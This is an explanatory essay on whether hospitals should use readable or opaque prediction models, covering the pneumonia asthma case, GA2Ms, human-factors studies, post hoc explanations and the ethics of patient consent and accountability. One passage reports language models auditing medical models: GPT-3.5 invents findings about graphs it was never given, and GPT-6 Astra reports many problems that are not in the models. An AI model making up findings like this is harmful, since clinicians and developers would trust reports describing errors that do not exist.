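p is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the graph for one variable, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of variables, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

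A program learns the graphs from past patients:

1. It starts with flat graphs. It then fits a very small decision tree to one variable, perhaps splitting patients at age 67, and adds a little of the tree's output to that variable's graph.
2. It repeats this many times across all the variables, and each new tree corrects some of the error that remains. The age graph becomes a staircase of small steps, which can take almost any shape.
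3. It ranks every possible pair of variables by how much of the remaining error the pair could explain, and adds the best ones. The pneumonia data offered 1,035 pairs, and the researchers kept the ten best, a number they chose by testing on held-back training patients.
4. It does all this 100 times on random samples of the patients and averages the results. The spread between the 100 versions gives each graph its error bars.

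The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns a total score into a probability. The baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Suppose a patient is 86 years old, which adds 0.35, and has a fever above 41.5°C, which adds about 1. If all the other graphs add zero, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 30%.

Suppose the same patient has asthma, and the asthma graph subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure). The risk falls to 24%. An expert who distrusts the asthma graph can flatten it, which brings the risk back to 30%, or redraw it to add 0.3, which raises the risk to 37%. Neither edit changes the other graphs or requires retraining the model. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so flattening one leaves their average score unchanged. But the expert still has to supply the new value, as with the logistic regression of the 1990s.

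### The 2015 results

Caruana and colleagues compared the GA2M with other methods on the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1997 study. They also tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The AUCs were as follows.

| | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
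| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.857 | 0.783 |

The GA2M was the most accurate model at ranking pneumonia patients by risk, and it did about as well as boosted trees on readmission. The pneumonia differences are small, though, and the paper gives no margins of error. The test set had only about 470 deaths, so the GA2M's lead of 0.008 over boosted trees could be due to chance.

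The comparison doesn't include the neural network that the original team rejected. If that network's AUC was about 0.02 above logistic regression's, it would have been about 0.86, close to the GA2M's. A readable model could then have matched the accuracy the team gave up, but confirming this would require testing both models on the same patients.

Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from fitting finer curves to each measurement. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges, such as ages 18–39 and 40–54. When the researchers gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of the 0.014 gap between the two models.

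### What the graphs exposed

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that anyone could see and edit. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since patients with these conditions may get earlier and more aggressive care. They recommended investigating further before removing or redrawing the graphs.

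The graph for heart rate was high at both ends and uninformative between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where most people's heart rates lie. The researchers checked the data and found no patients in that range, because the database had coded normal and missing values as zero. As a result, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the score would come from a part of the graph that was not based on any patients. A test on the same database would not reveal this, because the test patients had zeros too.

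Most patients also had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage. The graph showed that the model gave them a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. So the model had partly learned from the doctors' judgement, as the first Epic sepsis model seems to have done.

Other features of the graphs are harder to interpret. The risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86, then appears to drop above 100. The researchers suggest that retirement around 65 may change people's activity and insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They think the drop above 100 is probably not real, because so few patients were that old. They warn readers not to interpret the graphs causally. A bump could come from overfitting, another variable (recorded or not), or something true about patients. The graph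 alone does not show which, so an expert who smooths out every odd-looking bump will remove some real information along with the errors.

Larger models are also harder to inspect. A team could go through the pneumonia model's 56 graphs in a meeting or two, but the readmission model has 4,456. For that model, the researchers picked three patients and showed only the six graphs that added most to each one's risk. One patient had a 93% predicted risk of readmission, mainly because of frequent hospital stays, including 19 in the past year.

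This explains a high score well but is a poor way to find a wrongly low one. The list starts with the graphs that raise the patient's predicted risk most, so a mistaken protective effect like asthma's would be at the bottom. Ranking the graphs by how much the AUC drops without them is no better, because a graph for a rare illness hardly affects the AUC. The researchers also mention ranking them by the largest effect, up or down, that each has on any patient. That would work better for finding hidden errors, though someone would still have to decide how far down a list of 4,456 graphs to read.

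### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate on structured data, meaning tables whose columns measure something recognizable, such as age or blood pressure. She argues that complex methods often do no better than simple ones on such data once someone has prepared the variables well. One of her examples is COMPAS, the secret program for predicting re-arrest, which uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age and past crimes was equally accurate.

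She also argues that comparing methods on a fixed dataset misses much of the benefit of readability. People who can read a model find faults in the data, correct them and train a better model. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models were simple ones. The heart rate graph shows the kind of fault she means.

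Rudin writes that she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needs a black-box model, though she allows that such problems could exist. Her claim rests on one researcher's experience, so comparisons by people who were not trying to prove it are a better test.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) includes one such comparison, although it was not the study's main aim. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model on 25 facts about stroke patients from a large international trial, and tested them on about 7,600 patients who joined the trial later. For death within six months, the two readable models, logistic regression and a GA2M, both had an AUC of 0.794. The opaque models had AUCs of 0.792 for boosted trees and 0.789 for a neural network. The results for death or dependency were almost identical. The opaque models were no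 more accurate here, but the conditions suited the readable ones because doctors had chosen the 25 facts for their relevance to stroke and recorded them all at one moment.

Results on hospital records can be less clear. *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2026) compared several methods on Romanian records. In one subset of the data, with diagnoses among the inputs, one version of boosted trees had an AUC of 0.86, logistic regression 0.81 and another version of boosted trees 0.79. Without the diagnoses, logistic regression scored 0.72 and the two versions of boosted trees scored 0.69 and 0.66. The reported accuracies suggest a test set of only about 180 patients, so each AUC could easily be off by 0.05. The better version's 0.05 advantage over logistic regression when diagnoses were included may be real, and would matter to a hospital if so, but the study is too small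 to tell.

Additive models also have limits. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that keeping such a model small can stop it from learning complex relationships when there are very many variables, and that additive models become hard to interpret when there are more than two possible outcomes. For example, if a model predicts whether a patient will need home care, a ward or intensive care, each variable has a separate graph for each outcome. A rising graph for intensive care need not mean that its probability rises, because the graph for the ward may rise faster.

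### Images and whole patient histories

The case for readable models is weaker when the inputs mean nothing on their own. A GA2M for chest X-rays would need a graph for every pixel, and a doctor can learn nothing from the brightness of one pixel. The pneumonia data didn't have this problem because it included findings such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), but a person had to read the X-ray first, which is the work an image model is supposed to do.

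Rudin accepts that deep learning has made image models much more accurate. She argues that developers can still build some forms of interpretability into these models without losing accuracy, for example by basing predictions on similar past cases. This may help a radiologist, but a person still cannot read and check the whole calculation.

Patient histories are an intermediate case. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, can take in years of dated diagnoses, prescriptions and test results as one long sequence. To use a GA2M instead, a developer has to turn the history into a table. The readmission model used columns such as the number of hospital stays in the past three, six and twelve months. Such a table loses the order of events unless someone adds a column for it. The order can matter, since a rising creatinine level (a sign of failing kidneys) after a new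 prescription may mean something different from the same rise before it.

How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model probably depends on the outcome being predicted. Rudin's examples and the stroke and sepsis comparisons can't show this, because they all use tabular data. A developer can measure the loss in a particular case by building both kinds of model, and Rudin herself recommends building opaque models to find out what level of performance is possible. If the readable model comes close, there is little reason to use the opaque one.

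### Do people notice errors they can see?

The asthma story suggests that doctors will object to a bad rule if they can see it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a similar idea in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its full formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for both groups, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

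The formula had an obvious weakness because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. The researchers exploited this by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the predicted price was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than those who could not. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

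People who saw a short two-variable formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept them unadjusted.

The researchers suspected that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the errors. In the fourth, some people got a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model when they got no message, but there was no significant difference when they did.

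The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and doctors who know their patients might do better. The experiments also show a benefit of transparency, because the researchers could design the trap only after reading the formula and seeing how much it added for a bathroom. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Like the researchers, the pneumonia doctors who discussed the asthma rule in a meeting were looking for faults and had time to think about each part of the model. A doctor using a model to make one decision after another in an emergency department at 3 a.m. is in a very different position.

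The amount people have to read also affects how easily they can inspect a model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what models of kinds usually regarded as interpretable would predict, and how the predictions would change if an input changed. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of calculation steps rose. A GA2M needs only addition, but one with 56 graphs requires 56 readings for each patient.

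Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that many end users never want to see the model and would prefer a red, yellow or green signal. He wants clinicians to help find and correct the model's errors before a hospital starts using it. He also claimed that every machine-learning model trained on medical data has learned around half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He offered no count to support this, but if he is even roughly right, searching for errors before deployment matters far more than what clinicians might notice afterwards.

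### The dispute over post hoc explanations

If no readable model is accurate enough, a developer can keep the opaque one and add post hoc explanations, though critics doubt that these help. Liu and Yang warn that such explanations can mislead, citing a 2021 paper by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that calls current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope".

In Rudin's example, a saliency map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looked almost the same as one for why it might show a flute. The map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. She prefers to call such outputs summaries of a model's predictions rather than explanations.

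Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful (*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, Hastings Center Report). According to the journal's summary, post hoc explanations can improve users' working understanding of a model, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

The evidence on whether explanations improve clinicians' accuracy is mixed. In the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists did better with saliency maps than with the model alone. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with saliency maps added, but the last gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one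 in six, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians who rated an explanation method highly for understandability and trust, though greater trust is a benefit only if the model is reliable.

The most relevant evidence on hidden errors comes from models that are wrong in a consistent way. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the study covered 13 US states and randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician assessed nine cases for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

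With a standard model and explanations, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level. With a systematically biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2023). The clinicians worked from descriptions, so they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, but the result still counts heavily against using explanations as a safeguard.

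A plain warning may help more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of three experiments from 2026, asked people to classify invented tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. It concluded that warning them about AI error made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. This fits the apartment experiments, where a message about the unusual layout helped people correct the model. But a doctor can't tell from a general warning which predictions to doubt, and the message about the layout worked because the researchers already knew where the model would fail.

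Some researchers have tried to make explanations exact. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (Peixoto Chagas et al., 2026) applied logic-based explanations to boosted trees. These methods use the structure of the trees to find facts about a patient that guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. Such an explanation answers Rudin's objection that explanations are always wrong somewhere, but the prediction itself can still be wrong. For an asthma patient in the pneumonia data, an exact explanation might be that asthma and normal blood pressure guarantee a low risk score, and a doctor would still have to recognise that as dangerous.

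An approximate description of a model can be very close on average and still miss an error that affects a subgroup of patients. Liu and Yang planted errors in copies of their stroke models, including some that cut the predicted risk for a subgroup by one point of log odds. For a patient at 30% risk, this would lower the prediction to 14%. An analyst's 42-term description had no term that could reproduce such a subgroup exactly. It still accounted for at least 96.8% of the variation in the scores of every logistic regression copy, including those with a planted subgroup error, so that figure alone would not have alerted a developer to the problem.

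### Using language models to review the graphs

If people have too little time or attention to check every graph, software might do the first reading. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), including Caruana, gave GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, the graphs of a pneumonia model based on data from the same 78 hospitals as before. The full model was too long for GPT-4 to take in at once, so they gave it one graph at a time, converted to text, and asked it to describe each graph and point out anything surprising. They then asked for a ranked list of surprises across the whole model.

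GPT-4 flagged several patterns worth investigating. The risk of death fell at extremely high heart rates and at very high creatinine levels. Its output gave two possible explanations for the creatinine pattern, either that there were too few such patients or that they received more aggressive care. More aggressive care is also the doctors' explanation for the asthma pattern. GPT-4 also flagged some negative albumin levels, which are impossible.

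GPT-4's final list of six variables omitted asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain. The researchers do not discuss these omissions. GPT-4 may have commented on those graphs individually and then left them out of the summary, but a developer who relied on the list would still have missed the best-known error in the field, on the dataset that made it famous. The list did include blood pressure, because risk fell as pressure rose, but a doctor would expect that pattern in pneumonia, where very low blood pressure is a danger sign.

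The same paper contains an error that its human readers overlooked. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old. It read 0.29 off the age graph, converted that directly to a probability and answered 57%, which the researchers call correct. But the age graph gives only one part of the score, and GPT-4 left out the baseline. With a death rate of about 11% in the data, the baseline is about −2.1, the total is about −1.8, and the risk is about 14%. People who knew the method very well accepted a figure about four times the correct one, even though the model was built to be readable.

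Language models can also invent findings. When the researchers asked the older GPT-3.5 for surprises in a pneumonia model they hadn't given it, it listed five, with explanations. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), a follow-up, reports that GPT-4 did well on simple tasks with graphs, but reading a graph correctly is easier than judging whether a doctor should worry about it.

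Liu and Yang ran a stricter test with a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They mixed their 8 original stroke models with 24 copies in which they had planted errors, so they knew the right answers. Each flawed copy underestimated a subgroup's risk, reversed the effect of an established risk factor, or had a jump in risk with no medical basis. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It had no access to the models' internals and could only enter invented patients and check the predictions.

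GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on one model, a logistic regression with a small reversal. So an auditor can find many faults in an opaque model through queries alone, if it can run as many as it likes. A simple program found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the study does not show how well it would find a kind of error that nobody had thought of.

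GPT-6 Astra also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The planted flaw was nearly always first on the list, which would save a developer time. But GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unflawed models, so a worrying first item does not prove that anything is seriously wrong. A developer has to check each report against the model, and can use a program to do so.

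The researchers also asked GPT-6 Astra for unexpected relationships that might be true of patients. It proposed 601, and 11% of them held up in patients who had joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Most oddities in a flexible model are apparently noise, so the jumps in the pneumonia model's age graph may be noise too.

Checking a pattern on later patients is a good way to filter out noise, but the asthma pattern would pass that check as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients intensively. Someone would still have to know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia and ask how hospitals had treated the patients in the data.

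## What is the case against deploying a model nobody understands?

Some critics argue that hospitals should avoid models nobody understands, even very accurate ones, because neither test results nor explanations reliably reveal hidden errors. They also worry about how doctors respond to advice they cannot check, about patients who cannot get reasons, and about who is responsible for a bad decision. Some of these worries are about models too complex to follow, while others are mainly about models whose owners keep the calculation secret.

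### Errors that nobody has found

The pneumonia team decided against using its neural network because one known error suggested there were others. Caruana thinks the later readable model proved the team right, because it also rated patients with chest pain or heart disease as lower risk. He believes the network had learned the same pattern, although the rule learner had not. If so, a team that fixed only the asthma error before using the network could still have sent heart patients home.

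One error in a model is evidence of others when they are likely to have the same cause. Hospitals treat many illnesses aggressively, so data that make asthma look protective may make other dangerous conditions look protective too.

To decide whether this risk outweighs better accuracy, a developer could compare expected deaths. Suppose an opaque model's greater accuracy would save 4 more lives per 10,000 patients than a readable model, but there is a 20% chance that it contains a hidden error that would cause 30 deaths among the same number of patients. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 lives, more than the 4 saved, so the developer should reject the opaque model.

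But this conclusion depends on the 20%. The expected loss equals the expected benefit when the probability is 4/30, or about 13%. At 10%, the expected loss is 3 lives, and the developer should use the model. The critics offer no measured rate for such errors. If Caruana is right in guessing that every medical model has learned around half a dozen wrong things, some error is almost certain, but a developer can't infer from this how likely an error is to cost 30 lives.

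Finding one error can double the estimated chance of another. Suppose that in half of all hospital datasets, aggressive treatment makes dangerous illnesses look safe, and that a model trained on such data has a 40% chance of a further deadly error. Models trained on the other half have no such error. Before anyone looks, the chance is 20%. Once someone finds the asthma pattern, the developer knows the dataset is of the first kind, and the chance rises to 40%. The expected loss is then 12 lives.

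A readable model trained on the same data would start with the same errors, so its advantage depends on how often people find and fix them. The table still uses the original 20% and compares each option with a readable model that has no errors.

| | Lives saved by accuracy | Chance that the error remains | Expected deaths from it | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 4 | 20% | 6 | −2 |
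| Readable model, half of such errors found | 0 | 10% | 3 | −3 |
| Readable model, three quarters found | 0 | 5% | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Opaque model, half found by an audit | 4 | 10% | 3 | +1 |

With these numbers, the readable model is the better choice only if readers find more than two thirds of such errors. Nobody has measured how many they find in practice, and the apartment experiments give little reason to think they find enough. If an audit finds half of the errors in the opaque model, that model is better than even a flawless readable one. GPT-6 Astra's results on the stroke models suggest that such an audit may be feasible, at least for kinds of flaw that someone has already thought of.

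The calculation also treats all deaths alike. The 4 lives saved might be spread across all patients, while the 30 deaths would all be among people with one illness. A hospital could reasonably refuse that trade even if it lowered the expected number of deaths. The hospital would also have to check that either model is better than no model.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, make a similar argument about bias. They recall an image classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves perfectly, until an explanation method showed that it was relying on snow in the background. They also say Obermeyer and colleagues could have uncovered the bias in the care-management algorithm much more easily if they had been able to see how it reached its predictions. This second example is less convincing, because the company could have disclosed in one sentence that the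 algorithm predicted cost.

The argument from undiscovered errors therefore applies to both secrecy and complexity. Secrecy stops outsiders from looking for errors, and complexity makes it hard for anyone to recognise them.

### How doctors respond to advice they cannot check

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, therefore argue that a less accurate but interpretable model may do patients more good than an opaque one. They point to "algorithm aversion", in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. According to the research they cite, this is most common when users are experts in the field, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque, all of which could be true of a doctor using an opaque model.

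Suppose 100 patients on a ward need urgent treatment. An opaque model flags 80 of them, but doctors act on only half of its alerts, so 40 get the treatment. A readable model flags 75, and doctors act on 60% of its alerts, so 45 get it. Although it is less accurate, the readable model gets more patients treated as long as doctors act on more than about 53% of its alerts.

Accuracy may also matter less to doctors than developers assume. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One said it didn't have to be very accurate, since the pathologist would look at the area anyway. For that purpose, knowing why the AI picked an area may be more useful than greater accuracy.

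The paper draws two conclusions. The first is that developers should take doctors' preference for readable models into account even if it is a prejudice, because a model that doctors ignore helps nobody. This is a good reason to ask doctors what they would use, but training or a good track record might change their minds. The second is that the preference may be justified, because higher accuracy does not guarantee that patients do better. That is true, but it applies to readable models as well.

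The weak point is the assumption that doctors respond better to a model they can read, which the apartment experiments do not support. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard themselves mention a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. It cites evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones, and that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. Clinicians who can't tell which predictions are wrong may not correct many errors, even with explanations.

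Other critics fear that doctors will trust opaque models too much. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) argues that opacity can worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice. It cites a study in which pathologists under time pressure abandoned their own correct diagnoses because an AI gave them wrong ones. Critics therefore blame opacity both for doctors ignoring good advice and for doctors following bad advice. Both may happen, but a developer cannot know which will matter more on a given ward without studying that ward.

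Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard conclude that it will often be uncertain in advance whether an opaque model or a readable one would benefit patients more. They do not call for a ban on opaque models. Their argument is best read as a case for comparing the two on patients' outcomes rather than assuming that the readable one would do better.

Hospitals can also change how doctors use a model without making it more readable. In their 2026 defence of post hoc explanations, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. The third apartment experiment, in which people made their own estimates first, gives the second idea some support.

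The reason a model is opaque makes little difference to a doctor, who cannot check its advice either way. But if the calculation is simple but secret, the owner could solve the problem by showing it to the doctor.

### Reasons for the patient

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque models conflict with a patient's right to make an informed choice. Their argument goes as follows:

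1. If an AI system is more accurate and better informed than any doctor, doctors ought to follow its advice, other things being equal.
2. If the system is opaque, a doctor who follows it cannot say why it gave that advice.
3. To make an informed choice, the patient needs to understand the reasons for the advice.
4. So a doctor who follows the system cannot support an informed choice.

They illustrate this with an invented patient called Mary. A highly accurate neural network estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can say only that the network is usually right. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts as the treatment most likely to succeed and gives hormone treatment a low chance of success. Mary would much prefer hormone treatment. Her doctor can discuss the side effects of each treatment but cannot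 tell her why the network rates hormone treatment so poorly.

Bjerring and Busch object that Mary has to choose a treatment without information she needs. They do not claim that the network prevents her doctor from respecting her values. If its recommendation conflicts with those values, she and her doctor can choose another treatment. Bjerring and Busch accept that the example is extreme, since it assumes a network so complex that experts cannot even guess why it recommends what it does.

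Bjerring and Busch argue that opaque models differ from the unexplained treatments patients already accept, such as the many common drugs that doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how they worked. If a doctor doesn't understand a blood test, some specialist usually does. Even when nobody understands a drug, the doctor still knows who took part in the trials and how well it worked for them. A network might base its prediction on an unintelligible mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

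The first part of this answer is sound, but the second does not distinguish drugs from opaque models. A model's developers can also report who was in the test data and how often the predictions were right. If the network is well calibrated, Mary's doctor can tell her that about 92 of every 100 women with her score developed the cancer. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, just as with the people in a drug trial.

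That still doesn't answer Mary's question, but she may not need the answer to give valid consent. Blackman and Veerapen note that doctors often diagnose an illness as "idiopathic", meaning its cause is unknown, or reach a diagnosis only by ruling out the alternatives. They cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients have at least one symptom that gets no biomedical explanation. Few people think these patients can't consent to treatment, so Blackman and Veerapen suspect a double standard. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, also argues that rigorous validation can provide part of what patients and doctors need to choose autonomously.

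Blackman and Veerapen go further and argue that explanations add little to consent. A doctor who has other evidence about the patient can explain her own reasoning, they say, and one who has none could not judge the model's explanation anyway. The pneumonia case shows a gap in this argument, because a doctor can spot a bad reason without being able to produce the right answer. The project's doctors could not have calculated each patient's risk as well as the models did, but they knew enough to see that the asthma rule was suspicious.

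This matters most in Mary's second case. If the network rates hormone treatment poorly because doctors used to give it mainly to women too frail for surgery, its ranking is a poor guide to how Mary would do. She has good reason to ask why hormones rank so low, because the answer might show that the ranking does not apply to her. But a readable model trained on the same records could have the same fault, and she would also need to know how doctors had chosen the treatments.

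Bjerring is more optimistic about partial explanations in later work with Hatherley and Munch. They argue that a doctor can better explain an AI-assisted decision to a patient if the doctor can predict how the model's output would change with the patient's details. They also recommend giving users "institutional explanations", an idea from other researchers, which cover things such as who designed the system and what they did to avoid bias. These might help Mary decide whether to trust the network, but they wouldn't show her why her own risk is high.

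Bjerring and Busch's argument is mainly about complexity, because it depends on no expert anywhere being able to give the reasons. If a company kept a simple formula secret, someone there could still explain Mary's score, and her complaint would be that they refused to.

### Who answers for the decision

*Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (2025) separates the question of how a system works from the question of who is responsible for the way it works, which people often confuse. A hospital can settle who is responsible without knowing how the system works. For example, its contract could make the developer pay for harm caused by the model's errors, even if neither understands how those errors arose.

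Yoon and colleagues argue that the two questions are nevertheless connected. They imagine a well-tested model that misdiagnoses COVID-19 as a cold, so a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. In one version the doctor cannot understand the model, and in the other she understands its faulty reasoning and follows it anyway. She seems more to blame in the second. Interpretability therefore affects how responsible she is, and if she is less responsible when she cannot understand the model, the developers and testers may be more responsible.

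This shows that opacity can shift responsibility, but not that it leaves nobody responsible. It also suggests that doctors who use readable models may have to answer for errors they could have seen. Yoon and colleagues see a similar shift in the US exemption for software whose reasoning clinicians can review, with less scrutiny of the developer and more of the burden on the doctor.

Yoon and colleagues also describe a US case from 2018. A doctor followed a software program's recommendation and prescribed a young woman two weight-loss drugs that were unsafe for her in combination, and she died. A medical expert testified that the doctor should have stood between the software and the patient. The court at first ruled for the doctor and the software company because the expert did not know enough about programming, but an appeals court overturned that ruling. Yoon and colleagues say that the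 program would have been much harder to investigate because it was proprietary. But the expert's criticism of the doctor did not depend on how the program worked.

Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that what matters is whether a doctor made a reasonable decision with all the evidence available. They compare opaque models to clinical guidelines, which doctors use but don't have to obey. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines rest only on expert opinion. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor can read a guideline, even one based on poor evidence, but not an opaque model. If a guideline advised sending pneumonia patients home because they had asthma, many doctors would object.

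An opaque model makes it harder for a doctor to know what to do when she disagrees with it. Suppose she thinks a patient looks exhausted and needs to stay in hospital, but the model gives him a 2% risk of death. The prediction may reflect something she missed, or the model may lack information about how he looks. A list of the model's inputs would show whether it has that information, but not whether it weights its inputs correctly. If she could read the calculation, she would have a better basis for overruling the model and for defending her decision later.

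### Explaining harm afterwards

Ibrahim and Hudson argue that in high-risk settings, hospitals should presume it is wrong to use a model that will foreseeably prevent clinicians from justifying their decisions to patients. They are concerned with what a hospital can tell a patient after something goes wrong. The UK's statutory Duty of Candour requires health care providers to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and give an account of the known facts.

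They imagine a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department tired, unwell and slightly confused. A triage model rates her as low risk for sepsis, so staff send other patients to a senior doctor ahead of her. Hours later she goes into septic shock. A review finds that she takes beta-blockers, which had kept her heart rate down, and that the model relied heavily on heart rate. But nobody can tell why the model gave so little weight to her confusion, and the company refuses to disclose how it works.

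On this view, a model's opacity differs from ordinary medical uncertainty, in which people may not know why something happened but can still question those who made the decision. Doctors would not have to explain the mathematics of a neural network, but there should be an account of which findings drove the score, the medical reasoning behind it, and how reliable the model is for patients like the one being treated.

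The example combines secrecy with complexity. If the model were a weighted sum, the company could answer the question about confusion by disclosing one weight. If it were a neural network, disclosing the weights would not help much, but investigators could re-enter the woman's record with a faster heart rate or without the confusion and see how the score changed. They would need the right to run such tests, which a hospital could demand in its contract. *Beyond the algorithm*, a 2026 overview of ethics in radiology and cancer care, cites work concluding that opaque AI will remain hard to audit unless regulators force companies to make substantive disclosures.

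The legal duty also requires less than the paper's ethical standard. A hospital could truthfully tell the woman that the model missed her sepsis, that her beta-blockers probably contributed, and that it doesn't know why the model gave her confusion so little weight. That account is unsatisfying, but a patient harmed by a less accurate model would not be comforted to hear that the hospital chose it because its mistakes would be easier to explain.

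Ibrahim and Hudson accept that opaque models may sometimes be worth using, but they demand more as the risk rises. They do not object to an opaque program that predicts missed appointments, because its mistakes lead to little worse than an unnecessary reminder. For moderate-risk tools, they would accept post hoc explanations such as SHAP, although they warn that these can be unstable and misleading. High-risk triage and diagnostic systems would need reasoning that clinicians can understand and records that let investigators examine individual cases.

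### How a patient can challenge a score

Some critics say that fairness requires patients to be able to appeal against a decision, and that they cannot do this without knowing the reasons for it. This matters especially when a model helps to allocate something scarce, such as a liver or an intensive care bed, because a patient who loses out may have no alternative.

Blackman and Veerapen accept this argument against opaque models that make decisions on their own. They think European fundamental rights rule out such systems in medicine, although the papers they reviewed, from a May 2024 search, differ on whether EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. But they don't see this problem when a clinician makes the decision with the model's help, because the patient can ask the clinician for reasons and appeal against the decision.

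This reply works less well for patients with wrongly low scores. In Ibrahim and Hudson's example, clinicians were present, but the woman's score put her behind other patients in the queue without anyone examining her and deciding that she could safely wait. Even if a clinician reviews every alert, patients who don't trigger one may not know that a model scored them, so they cannot ask for a review.

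A patient can make some complaints about a model without understanding its internal calculations. She can show that it used a wrong diagnosis if she knows what data it had about her, and she can object to its target if she knows what it was built to predict. The patient group that challenged the UK's liver scheme in 2015, for example, needed to know only about its five-year limit on survival. A developer could therefore make both kinds of complaint possible even for a neural network.

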